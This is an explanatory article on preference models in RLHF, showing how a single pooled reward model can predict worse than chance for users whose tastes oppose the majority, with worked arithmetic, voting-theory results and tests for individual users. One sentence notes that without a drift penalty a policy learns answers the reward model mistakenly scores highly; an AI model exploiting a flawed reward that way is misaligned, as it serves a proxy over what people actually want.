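# How a single preference model can reverse the judgments of atypical users, and when to personalise

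## Preference models and what pooling assumes about users

A preference model, or reward model, is a program that gives the higher score to whichever of two answers it predicts a person will prefer. Companies that build chatbots fit such models to large collections of human choices and then use the scores in place of a human judge, since people can't judge every answer a system might write. Developers usually build a population model, fitting one preference model to the pooled choices of many users and applying it unchanged to all of them. A personal model instead gives scores that depend on which user is judging. It needs data from each user, and whether it is worth building depends on how far, and in what ways, users differ. A population model predicts most people's preferences passably, but it can predict less accurately than chance for people whose criteria conflict with the majority's.

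### From choices to scores

The raw material is a comparison. A rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the one they like better. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of someone who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells them they'll be fine and should stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges the stress, suggests one quick practice run and then rest. Neither reply is wrong, and the choice between them comes down to tone. Length works the same way: Lambert sets a one-sentence answer about sleeping better beside a full page of headings and bullet points. Raters often can't state the rule they follow in such cases, and they don't have to, because the method needs only their picks. (*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes a variant in which raters may declare a tie.)

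The Bradley–Terry model is the standard formula that connects picks to scores. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 0.5 and B scores −1.5, the difference is 2. The model then predicts that A will win about 88% of comparisons, because 1/(1 + e^−2) ≈ 0.88. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of −2 gives 12%. Lambert points out that only the difference counts, so adding ten to both scores leaves the prediction at 88%.

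The formula includes noise, so someone whose taste matches the scores exactly will still pick B 12 times in 100, because of inattention, mood, or how close the two answers were.

Fitting uses the same formula to infer scores from recorded choices. The model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into one number. For each recorded choice, the training program computes the probability that the current scores give to the answer the rater picked, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as a penalty. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.13 if the rater picked A and 2.13 if the rater picked B. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty over the whole dataset, a procedure called maximum likelihood. The penalty for a confident wrong prediction here is about seventeen times that for a confident right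 one, so choices that contradict the scores strongly influence them.

### What developers do with the scores

The best-known use of preference models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human comparisons and fit a preference model to them, and finally use the preference model to score the language model's answers and adjust the language model towards answers that score well. The model that produces the answers is called the policy. The last step maximises the average score of the policy's answers, minus a penalty for drifting away from the language model it started as (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*). The score is only a proxy for what people want, and without the penalty the policy ends up producing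 answers that the preference model mistakenly scores highly.

A developer can also use a preference model without changing the policy. In best-of-n, the developer generates several answers to the same prompt, scores them with the preference model and shows the user only the highest-scoring one. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues did this with up to 40 candidate answers per prompt in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025).

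Pooled preferences are also used to compare language models. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, ranked 21 models by pooling people's ratings into head-to-head wins, without fitting a preference model. The ranking depended on whose ratings were pooled. Compared with the overall order, PaLM 2 fell four places when the pool included only participants in the United States, and Mistral 7B rose seven when it included only participants in Africa.

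In all of these uses the developer consults the user once, or never, and the scores do the rest.

### Features and weights

To describe how two users differ, we need to specify how their scores depend on an answer's features. The simplest useful form is linear, where a score is a weighted sum of the features and each user has their own weights.

score for user u = (u's weight on feature 1 × amount of feature 1) + (u's weight on feature 2 × amount of feature 2) + …

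Suppose the population model scores answers on two features, length in hundreds of words and bluntness on a scale from 0 (very gentle) to 4 (brutal), with weights of +0.5 on length and −1 on bluntness. An answer of 300 words with bluntness 1 scores 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and an answer of 100 words with bluntness 2 scores 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. These are the two scores that gave the 88% in the Bradley–Terry example. The sign of a weight determines whether more of the feature raises or lowers the score, and its size determines how much the feature matters relative to the others. Together, the population model's weights make up the consensus direction.

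Barreto and colleagues build their models in this form. For their tests, they defined 13 features, including length and the number of adverbs, and had each synthetic user either like or dislike each one. Even this small set allows 2^13, or 8,192, different users. In a working system, training uses the comparisons to find the features instead of relying on a hand-written list, usually by extracting them from the long list of numbers a language model uses to represent a text. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,096 of these numbers in its experiments.

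Eldagla and colleagues also split each user's weights in two:

user's weights = shared weights + personal deviation

Setting every deviation to zero leaves a population model. The split is convenient because it narrows the question of whether a personal model is needed to whether the deviations improve predictions of choices not used in fitting.

The linear form is a simplification. A person might like bluntness in a short answer and dislike it in a long one, which separate weights on length and bluntness can't represent. The usual fix is to add a feature for the combination. Adding features lets the linear form represent many more preferences, but each one adds a weight to estimate for every user.

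### What pooling leaves out

A pooled dataset lists prompts, answers and choices. It does not list who chose. Li and colleagues call the resulting assumption preference uniformity. Written out, it is

P(A preferred to B, given the prompt and the user) = P(A preferred to B, given the prompt)

for every user. Developers seldom state it, and often they could avoid it, since whoever collects the comparisons frequently has an identifier for each rater and simply doesn't pass it on to the fitting program. An anonymous number per rater would be enough.

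A preference model that doesn't take account of who the user is can at best predict the average preference. Barreto and colleagues describe this as postulating a single user whose preferences match the population's average, though this user may not resemble any real one. In their illustration, 51% of the audience prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49% prefer the other. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry score difference is only about 0.04, which would suit a person who is almost indifferent, even though every member of the audience may have a firm preference. If the developer always serves the more popular answer, 49% of users get the answer they like less every time. If the developer serves each answer in proportion to its support, everyone gets the answer they like less about half the time.

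But a different audience would produce the same 0.04. If every user were wavering between the two answers, the pooled choices would also split 51 to 49, and one model for everybody would be exactly right. The two audiences look the same without user identities, but a few related choices from each identified user would distinguish them, because only users with firm preferences choose consistently.

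Real splits are not always so even, but they are common. In the ratings from Kirk and colleagues' US participants, the single language model that would please the most people ranked first against three random other models only 45% of the time.

When a program pools all comparisons with equal weight, as the one used by Eldagla and colleagues does, the imagined user also leans towards the raters who supplied the most comparisons. A rater who supplied 300 counts ten times as much as one who supplied 30.

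None of this makes pooling a mistake in general. Li and colleagues grant that assuming uniform preferences may be reasonable when the aim is to find what people agree on, such as a preference for factual and safe answers. The assumption is less reliable for style, where tastes conflict.

### Four users, one population model

How much the assumption harms a given person depends on how their weights compare with the consensus. Suppose the population model still has weights of +0.5 on length and −1 on bluntness, and has zero weight on a new third feature, the number of jokes. Here are four people who use the same chatbot.

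- Marta shares the consensus. Her weights are +0.5 and −1, like the model's.
- Tom weights the same things differently. He also prefers long answers to short and gentle to blunt, but length is nearly all he cares about: +1 and −0.25.
- Ines has a taste unrelated to the consensus. Length and bluntness leave her cold, and she wants jokes.
- Karl is opposed. He likes his answers short and blunt, with weights of −0.5 and +1.

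Each person judges the same four pairs of answers. For each pair, the table gives the features of answer A minus those of answer B, the difference between the population model's scores, and the answer each person would pick if they followed their weights without noise.

| Pair | Length | Bluntness | Jokes | Population model | Marta | Tom | Ines | Karl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −1 | +1 | +2.0 → A | A | A | A | B |
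| 2 | +1 | −2 | −1 | +2.5 → A | A | A | B | B |
| 3 | +3 | +2 | +1 | −0.5 → B | B | A | A | A |
| 4 | −2 | +1 | −1 | −2.0 → B | B | B | B | A |
| Model correct | | | | | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The bottom row shows each person's pairwise accuracy, which is the share of a user's comparisons, unseen in training, on which the model picks the same answer as the user. Random guessing would score 50%. Real figures are less extreme than these because the noise in the Bradley–Terry formula keeps accuracy below 100% even for a user who agrees with the model perfectly, and above zero for one who opposes it perfectly. If all four people choose with that noise (and Ines has a weight of +1 on jokes), the expected accuracies for these pairs are 83% for Marta, 68% for Tom, 50% for Ines and 17% for Karl.

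The model misjudges Tom's preferences only on pairs where length and bluntness favour different answers, such as the third, where A is much longer but also much ruder. It already has the direction of his preferences right, so better emphasis would help him. For Ines, the scores are no better than a coin flip, and averaged over many answers they neither help nor hurt. Karl is a reversed user, which means the population model is wrong about him more often than right and its scores correlate negatively with his own. The scores are as informative about him as about Marta, but in the opposite direction. Ines and Karl are both outlier users, people whose criteria lie far from the consensus, but a report that only counts outliers would not show that Ines gets noise while Karl gets the opposite of what he wants.

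A user can also be partly reversed, opposing the consensus on one feature but agreeing with it overall. Tom becomes such a user if his weight on bluntness changes from −0.25 to +0.25, so that he mildly enjoys a rude answer. His four picks and his score of 3 out of 4 stay the same, so his accuracy on these pairs doesn't reveal the change.

Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, draws similar distinctions for judgments of faces, artworks, photographs and jokes. Tom's case corresponds to same-sign reweighting, in which everyone agrees which end of each scale is better and differs only in emphasis. Karl's corresponds to reversal, which Higashi pictures as the tail of a continuous spread of weights that runs past zero, with no gap between the majority and its opponents. If so, users like Karl need not form a separate group, because their weights may lie only a little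 further along the same spread than those of users like Tom. Higashi also includes taste tied to a particular item, which the table lacks. For example, a reader may dislike one answer because it sounds like a former boss, and no weight on any shared feature will predict that.

### Two datasets that keep user identities

To sort real people into these kinds, a researcher needs many choices from each person and an identifier that links those choices. Two public datasets of people's judgments on chatbot answers provide both, and much of the evidence on personal models comes from them.

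Kirk and colleagues collected the PRISM dataset in late 2023. It contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, had with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, many of them deliberately controversial, and rated up to four opening answers from 1 to 100. Researchers can convert these ratings into pairwise choices. A pseudonymous identifier links each rating to a survey of the participant's background and stated values.

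Community Alignment comes from Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a paper they revised in February 2026, and contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Annotators picked one answer out of four, and for the opening prompts the researchers had a language model write three of the four so as to represent diverse values, which gave people something to disagree about. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so disagreement over the very same answers is visible. (The 15,000 people who also appear in the paper took part in a separate survey and are not the dataset's annotators, though Eldagla and colleagues describe the dataset by that number.)

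The datasets differ most in how much data they have on each person. By Zhang and colleagues' count, the median participant made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. With only 19 comparisons, it is hard to tell whether a model predicts 40% or 60% of a person's choices correctly.

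## How pooling produces reversed judgments

A population model gives each answer a single score, which has to fit everyone's choices. When people disagree, the score fits some of their choices badly. The arithmetic is easiest to follow with two answers and two groups of users.

### Two groups, one score

Suppose a chatbot can answer a question concisely or at length. Four users in five like concise answers and pick the concise one with probability 0.9. The remaining fifth like detail and pick the concise one with probability 0.1. When a developer pools their choices, the share of comparisons that the concise answer wins is

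0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put the concise answer ahead by 1.05, since 1/(1 + e^−1.05) ≈ 0.74. The model therefore picks the concise answer every time, which is right 90% of the time for the majority and 10% of the time for the minority. The average over all users is 74%, which looks like the accuracy of an ordinary preference model and doesn't show that the model does worse than chance for one user in five.

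The minority's choices roughly halve the difference between the two scores, which would be 2.20 without them. But they don't change which answer scores higher, and only the order matters in best-of-n. A developer who filters answers that way would show everyone the same answer whether or not the minority had taken part.

Li and colleagues prove two lemmas. The first is that the fitted probability that one answer is preferred to another equals the share of raters who chose it, here 0.74, which they describe as majority voting. The second is that the minority's true probability is always further from the pooled one than the majority's is, and that this distance grows as the majority grows. In the example, the distance is 0.64 for the minority and 0.16 for the majority. Each distance is the other group's share of the population multiplied by the gap of 0.8 between the groups. If the majority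 grows from 80% to 95% of users, the pooled probability rises to 0.86, the minority's distance rises to 0.76, and the majority's falls to 0.04. Overall accuracy also rises, to 86%, so the model looks better even though its probabilities fit the minority less well.

Barreto and colleagues use a game to show how much it helps to know who is asking. A player chooses one of two answers and wins if a randomly drawn user prefers it. A player who must choose before learning who the user is does best by always choosing the concise answer, and wins 74% of the time. If the player first learns who the user is, and knows that user's taste, the win rate rises to 90%. The whole gain of 16 percentage points comes from minority users, for whom the player's win rate rises from 10% to 90%, while the rate for majority users stays the same.

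The example is clear-cut because the two groups have exactly opposite preferences and the answers differ in only one respect. Most users disagree with the consensus about some things and agree about others, so we need to determine how much disagreement produces a reversal.

### The angle between a user and the model

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes users as the example of Marta, Tom, Ines and Karl did. It limits only the overall size of a user's weights, so a user may weight everything the opposite way from everyone else. A user's weights and the consensus direction can be drawn as two arrows in the space of features, and pairwise accuracy depends on the angle θ between them.

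To see why, take a pair of answers and subtract B's features from A's. The result is a third arrow. The user picks A if this difference points into the half of the space on their own arrow's side, and the model scores A higher if it points into the half on the consensus side. The two halves overlap except in two wedges, each with an angle of θ. In one wedge the user picks A and the model picks B, and in the other it is the reverse. If differences point in every direction equally often, the wedges take up 2θ out of a full circle of 2π, which leaves

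share of pairs on which user and model agree = 1 − θ/π

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) derives this formula for any two people, or a person and an aggregate, whose preferences are linear. Under the same assumption about differences, cos θ equals the correlation between the user's scores and the model's, so this correlation determines the expected accuracy.

| Correlation of scores | Angle | Pairs on which they agree |
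|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26° | 86% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 67% |
| 0.1 | 84° | 53% |
| 0 | 90° | 50% |
| −0.1 | 96° | 47% |
| −0.5 | 120° | 33% |
| −0.9 | 154° | 14% |

A user counts as reversed when the correlation is below zero, but the effect is small if it is only slightly negative. At a correlation of −0.1, the model predicts 47% of the user's choices correctly, and it would take many comparisons to distinguish that user from one at +0.1.

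Tom's score on the four pairs in the earlier table stayed at 3 out of 4 when his weight on bluntness changed from −0.25 to +0.25. But the formula shows that over pairs that differ in every direction, his expected agreement with the model drops from 73% to 57%. With his weight on length still at +1, the model would be wrong about him more than half the time only if his weight on bluntness exceeded +0.5.

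Noise in people's choices moves all of these figures towards 50% but not past it. For example, if a user chooses against their own criteria on a random 10% of pairs, 67% becomes 63% and 33% becomes 37%.

A more serious problem is that real answers don't differ equally in every direction. A hypothetical user, Nadia, likes length exactly as much as the consensus does (+0.5) and likes bluntness as much as the consensus dislikes it (+1). If answers vary equally in length and bluntness, she agrees with the model on 30% of pairs. If they vary three times as much in length as in bluntness, and the differences follow a bell curve on each feature, she agrees on 63%. If all answers had the same length, she would never agree. Her taste is the same in all three cases, so whether someone is a reversed user depends on the pairs of answers as well as on the person. A figure measured on one collection of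 answers may therefore not hold for another.

The formula also assumes that a user's weights are fixed. A person who wants blunt code reviews and gentle medical advice has two sets of weights, and could be close to the consensus for one kind of prompt and opposed to it for the other.

### Reversal without a separate minority

The 80/20 example puts a wide gap between the majority and its opponents, but a continuous spread of weights like the one Higashi describes has no gap. Suppose users' weights on one feature follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean above zero. The pooled weight is then positive, and the users on the opposite side are simply those in the part of the curve below zero:

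share of users on the opposite side = Φ(−mean/SD)

SD is the standard deviation of the weights across users, and Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the mean is two standard deviations above zero, 2% of users have weights below zero. If it is one standard deviation above, 16% do. At 0.62, the ratio Higashi measured for abstract against figurative art, the formula gives 27%.

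Most of the users below zero are only slightly below it. With a mean of 0.62, a standard deviation of 1, and pairs of answers that differ by one unit of the feature, the model is wrong more often than right for 27% of users, but its accuracy is below 40% for only 15% of all users and below 30% for 7%. In the 80/20 population, its accuracy is 10% for every minority user. So two populations with similar numbers of reversed users can differ a good deal in how inaccurate the model is for those users.

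The share of users whose judgments are reversed doesn't by itself show whether a population has two camps or a continuous spread. In the 80/20 population, where the weights are equal and opposite, the ratio of mean to standard deviation is 0.75, so wrongly applying the bell-curve formula would give 23%, close to the true 20%. A developer facing two camps might only need to fit two models and assign each user to one, but a continuous spread has no natural dividing line.

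These shares are for a single feature. With several features, many more users oppose the consensus on at least one than oppose it overall. Suppose there are four equally important features, each with a mean-to-standard-deviation ratio of 0.62, and users' tastes on different features are independent. On each feature 73.2% of users are on the consensus side, so 71% oppose the consensus on at least one, because 1 − 0.732^4 ≈ 0.71. A user is reversed overall only if their opposition outweighs their agreement across all four features together. The mean along the consensus direction is now √4, or 2, times as large while the standard deviation stays the same, so the share reversed overall is Φ(−1.24), about 11%. Counting everyone with at least one opposite weight would therefore give more than six times as many reversed users as counting only those for whom the model is usually wrong.

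The calculation assumes that tastes are independent, but people who like short answers may well also like blunt ones. If all personal deviations were perfectly correlated, the share reversed overall would rise back to 27% regardless of the number of features, because a user who opposed the consensus on one feature would oppose it on all of them.

Errors in estimating the weights also add to the apparent spread, which makes more users look reversed than really are. When the average weight is twice the true spread, only 2% of users are on the opposite side. If the estimation errors are 1.5 times as large as the true spread, the estimates would put 13% there.

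### When the majority is on the wrong side

Pooling can also reverse the judgments of a majority, because the option chosen most often isn't always the one most people prefer. Suppose 60% of users mildly prefer concise answers and pick them with probability 0.6. The other 40% strongly prefer long answers and pick the concise one with probability 0.05. The concise answer wins 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 38% of comparisons, so the long answer gets the higher score, and the model matches the majority's choices only 40% of the time. The lemma of Li and colleagues still holds, since it concerns distance from the pooled probability, and the minority's probability is 0.33 away while the majority's is only 0.22 away. But a group can be closer to the pooled probability and still be on the opposite side of 50% from it.

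With three or more answers, the one a majority prefers can lose even if each person's judgments never change. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that pooled preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, an old voting rule. They define an answer's Borda count as the average probability that it is preferred to the others on the list. With a fixed group of voters, this amounts to counting the answer's head-to-head wins across all voters.

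In this example, five users rank three answers. Three users rank them B, A, C from best to worst, and the other two rank them A, C, B. Each cell in the table gives the number of users who prefer the row's answer to the column's.

| | over A | over B | over C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

A comes first with 7 wins, although three of the five users prefer B to A. B also beats C by three to two. B is therefore a Condorcet winner, which *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) defines as an answer that a majority prefers to each of the others. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) works through the same case with favourite colours and calls the outcome counterintuitive.

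At the best-fitting scores, a small change to any one score can't lower the average penalty, so each answer's total predicted wins must equal its total actual wins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this identity to the mathematician Zermelo, whose work came before Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against any given opponent, so it must also have more total wins. Ranking answers by score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by total wins, whatever happened in any single contest.

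Solving the condition for the five users gives A a score 0.31 higher than B's and 1.55 higher than C's. The model then predicts that A beats B 58% of the time, when 40% of users choose A. It predicts 82% for A over C, when the true figure is 100%, and 78% for B over C, when the true figure is 60%. All three predictions are wrong, but each answer's predicted total across its two comparisons matches its actual total. The lemma about vote shares is no longer exact here, because three answers produce three vote shares but only two independent score differences to fit them with.

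None of the five users counts as reversed by overall accuracy, because the model agrees with each of them on two pairs out of three. But the model disagrees with the three who prefer B about which of the two leading answers is better, and that comparison determines which answer best-of-n shows them.

A developer can rule this out if the pooled choices follow a Bradley–Terry model or, more generally, satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) shows that a Condorcet winner then also has the top Borda count. Strong stochastic transitivity means that if B beats A and A beats C, B must beat C by at least the larger of those two margins. In the example, B beats A with 60% and A beats C with 100%, so B would have to beat C with 100%, but it gets only 60%. Even if each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model and therefore meet the condition, the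 pooled choices may not, so the case for assuming it is weakest where users differ most.

Majority rule isn't obviously the right standard either, because a comparison records which answer a user preferred but not how much the choice mattered to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an assistant that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The pooled model learns to give lower scores to answers that mention the grant. This slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms those who need the grant, so following the majority leaves students worse off on average.

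They also construct a case in which the pooled model goes against both the majority preference and the average benefit. Answer a is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest. Answer b is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and answer c is worth 2 to everyone. Sixty per cent prefer a to b, and a is worth 6 on average against 2.8 for b. Yet the pooled model ranks b higher, because b has the higher Borda count, 0.60 against 0.57, as more people prefer it to c than prefer a to c. Halpern and colleagues describe the general tendency as rewarding broad acceptability and marking down answers that divide people. That may be sensible when everyone will see the same answer, but it's harder to defend for a chatbot that can answer each person separately.

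No algorithm can recover the strength of people's preferences from anonymous comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a counterexample with two populations, each choosing between answer b and an alternative worth nothing to anyone. In the first population, half the people gain 3 from b and the other half lose 1. In the second, half gain 1 and the other half lose 3. Both populations split evenly between the two answers, so their data look identical, but b is beneficial on average in the first and harmful in the second.

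### Where the Borda result breaks down

The theorem describes an ideal case in which data is unlimited, every pair of answers is compared equally often, and the program can set each answer's score freely. Real training meets none of these conditions, which can change whose judgments the model reverses.

The result can also depend on which answers are on the list. If the five users' list gains an answer B′, a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B that everyone ranks just below it, B's total rises to 11 and A's only to 9. B now comes first and the two users who prefer A lose out, although no one's opinion of A or B has changed. Halpern and colleagues argue that this is especially likely with language models, because they tend to produce many variants of a few basic answers. They describe a proposed correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others on the list, but someone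 has to choose how to measure that similarity.

Developers also often replace the individual votes on a pair with the majority's choice before fitting. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. B wins both of its contests and A wins one, so B comes first even without the paraphrase. In the 80/20 example, this step would turn the concise answer's 74% share into 100%, and the minority's votes would no longer affect even the model's confidence.

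The assumption of free scores is the least realistic, since a model that scores answers it has never seen must compute those scores from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues prove that a model whose scores are linear in a fixed set of features can rank answer B above answer A even when every rater prefers A. The model uses the same weights for all comparisons, and the comparisons that are most numerous or have the largest differences in features influence those weights most. If two answers differ in a way that has little influence on the weights, the model can rank them in the wrong order even though all raters agree. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how often they occur. Still, a wrong ranking isn't proof that users disagree, because the model may have too few features to represent what they agree on.

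Users can also change the outcome on purpose. If the three who prefer B to A falsely rank A last, the totals become 6 for B, 5 for C and 4 for A, so B wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count has long been known for this weakness, and that raters who understand it have a reason to misreport their preferences.

### Estimating a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues call their remedy distributional preference learning. Their model outputs a distribution of scores for each answer, to represent the different values that the answer has for different people or by different criteria. In one version the distribution is a bell curve, for which the model outputs a mean and a standard deviation. In another, the model spreads probability over ten fixed score levels. Training maximises the probability that a random draw from the chosen answer's distribution exceeds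 a random draw from the other's. With bell curves, that probability is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(SD of A² + SD of B²))

If A's mean is 1 higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, the formula gives 92%. If A's standard deviation is 3 instead and the means are unchanged, it gives 63%.

Anonymous choices can contain information about this spread because they show how an answer fares against different opponents. A mediocre answer loses to good ones and beats bad ones, while a divisive answer wins some comparisons and loses others against both. In a synthetic test, Siththaranjan and colleagues numbered the alternatives from 0 to 1. Up to 0.8, the value of an alternative was its number. Above that, a hidden coin flip made the value either double the number or zero, and the fitted distributions were wide in this range.

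They then tried the method on a collection of chatbot comparisons by the company Anthropic, in which raters judged some pairs by which answer was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. Because the criterion could be inferred from the prompts, the researchers had a language model relabel a random half of the data by the opposite one. They then measured r², the proportion of the variation in scores that the answers account for. Hidden differences between judgments account for the rest. With the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The drop shows that the method can detect conflicting criteria without labels for which criterion applied. But the conflict in this test was between two instructions, not between people with different tastes.

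In the same experiment, helpfulness and harmlessness were unrelated on ordinary prompts, but not opposed. An ordinary preference model trained only on harmlessness picked the more helpful answer on 49.5% of these prompts, about what the angle formula gives for a correlation of zero. The two criteria do clash on some prompts, such as those that try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of such prompts. When the researchers used the ten-level version and compared answers by the bottom 1% of their distributions, that share fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

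Scoring by the bottom of the distribution avoids answers that some people would strongly reject. In the concise-or-long example, it might lead a developer to serve a medium-length answer. That could well be better for the minority than a concise one, but everybody would still get the same answer.

The distribution can't show which side of a disagreement an individual user is on. Karl's developer could learn from it that people disagree about blunt answers, but not that Karl likes them. The formula also draws the scores of A and B independently, so it can't represent that the people who value the concise answer highly are the same people who put little value on the long one. The method treats both careless rating and firm, opposite tastes as hidden context, so either can produce a wide distribution.

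Separating the different tastes in a population takes more than one choice from the same person. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that this requires rankings of three or more answers. Halpern and colleagues cite results that two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the mix of tastes, under some conditions on how preferences work. The two requirements are similar, since a ranking of three answers contains three comparisons by one person.

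In the 80/20 example, a second comparison helps distinguish a divided population from a uniform one with the same pooled share. If each user chooses twice between a concise and a long answer, they make the same choice both times in 82% of cases. If every user instead had a 74% chance of picking the concise answer each time, that would happen in only 62% of cases, although the pooled share is 74% in both populations. Two choices can also help identify which group a user belongs to. Someone in the 80/20 population who picks the long answer twice has about a 95% chance of belonging to the minority. This inference is unusually easy because the groups' preferences differ so much and we know the groups' sizes in advance.

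## Testing whether the model is wrong for a particular user

Real users are harder to classify than those in the 80/20 example. To test whether a population model is wrong for a particular user, a developer needs dozens of comparisons from that person and a way to rule out noise, because the preferences of a user who agrees with the model can look reversed by chance.

### Choosing the comparisons

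The developer should start by showing many users the same pairs of answers. If each user judges answers to their own prompts, low agreement with the model could come from the pairs rather than the user. Nadia's agreement ranged from 0% to 63% depending on how the answers varied. Pairs that the model scores almost equally are of little use, because at a score difference of 0.1, even someone who shares the consensus picks the higher-scoring answer only 52% of the time.

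Next, the developer sets aside whole prompts for testing, along with every answer to them. A person who rates four answers to one prompt, as in PRISM, produces up to six pairs. If the developer set aside only single pairs, a model trained on A over B and B over C would easily predict A over C. In *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, Glickman (2026) recommends that held-out data match the prediction task. A chatbot will mostly receive new prompts, so the test prompts should be new too.

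The developer should also keep the user's own choices out of the population model's training data, since a user who rates a lot can pull the consensus towards their own taste. The developer should then look for accidental clues to the right answer, such as the formatting fault that inflated accuracy in one published trial.

### Scoring one user

The model's pairwise accuracy for a single user means little without a confidence interval. If the model predicts 6 of the user's 15 choices correctly, its accuracy is 40%, but the 95% interval runs from 20% to 64% (by Wilson's formula, which suits small samples). With 60 correct out of 150, the accuracy is again 40%, but the interval runs from 33% to 48%, which excludes the 50% expected by chance.

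When a user is tested on only a few comparisons, chance can make the model appear to reverse that user's judgments. If the model's true accuracy for a user is 60%, it will still get 7 or fewer of 15 comparisons right 21% of the time. A developer who tested 1,000 such users and counted everyone with measured accuracy below 50% would report about 213 reversed users when there were none.

A stricter rule counts a user's judgments as reversed only if the model gets so few of their comparisons right that a coin toss would be unlikely to do as badly. On 15 comparisons, a coin toss gets 4 or fewer right 5.9% of the time and 3 or fewer 1.8% of the time, so at the usual 5% level only 3 or fewer is good evidence of reversal. The table applies this rule to other numbers of comparisons, including the medians in PRISM (19) and Community Alignment (67).

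| Comparisons | Chance that a user at 60% scores below half | Highest score that is evidence of reversal | Chance of detecting a user at 40% | Chance of detecting a user at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 21% | 3 | 9% | 30% |
| 19 | 19% | 5 | 16% | 47% |
| 67 | 5% | 26 | 47% | 95% |
| 150 | under 1% | 64 | 77% | almost 100% |

The strict rule avoids false alarms but misses most mildly reversed users. With 15 comparisons, it would detect Karl, for whom the model's expected accuracy was 17%, about three times in four. It would detect a user for whom the expected accuracy was 40% only one time in eleven. A developer who finds no reversed users in a dataset like PRISM therefore has little evidence about whether it contains mildly reversed ones.

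These figures hold only if the comparisons are independent. If a user's 15 comparisons come from only five prompts, they contain less information than 15 independent ones, so the interval should be wider. The simplest remedy is to use one pair per prompt. Otherwise, the developer can compute the interval by resampling whole prompts.

Testing many people also produces flukes. Among 1,000 users for whom the model has a 50% chance of being right on each judgment, about 18 would score 3 or fewer out of 15. The number of users who fail the test is informative only if it is well above the number expected by chance.

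### Repeating some comparisons

More comparisons reduce the noise from sampling, but they can't remove the noise in the user's own choices. To measure that, the developer has to ask the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers that a chatbot wrote with and without access to their personal details. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 repeats. The figure was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

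These percentages limit how accurately any model can predict a person's choices. If a person picks the answer they lean towards with probability c each time, two picks on the same pair match with probability c² + (1 − c)². A 68% match implies that c is about 0.8. A model that always predicted the answer these people lean towards would therefore be right roughly 80% of the time, and one that always predicted the other answer would be right roughly 20% of the time. So if a model is 40% accurate for such a user, it favours the answer they lean towards on only a third of pairs, because 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 2/3 = 0.4.

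The repeat should come after a delay and with the two answers in swapped positions, as in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where annotators rated how similar two answers were. Their overall similarity ratings were identical in 16 of 24 repeats and never moved by more than one point out of five. A user who always clicks on the left would look perfectly consistent if the order stayed the same, but picks a different answer when the positions are swapped. The same study included pairs of identical answers as an attention check. A user who calls one of two identical answers much better probably isn't reading them.

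### Correcting correlations for noise

Some tests correlate a user's scores or rankings with the model's instead of counting correct predictions. Noise weakens these correlations in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(user's reliability × model's reliability)

Reliability here is the proportion of the variation in measured scores that would persist in a repeat measurement. Suppose a user's true correlation with the model is 0.5, the user's measured scores have a reliability of 0.2, and the model's scores have no noise. The observed correlation will be about 0.5 × √0.2 ≈ 0.22. A developer who ignored the noise would conclude that the user's taste was only weakly related to the consensus.

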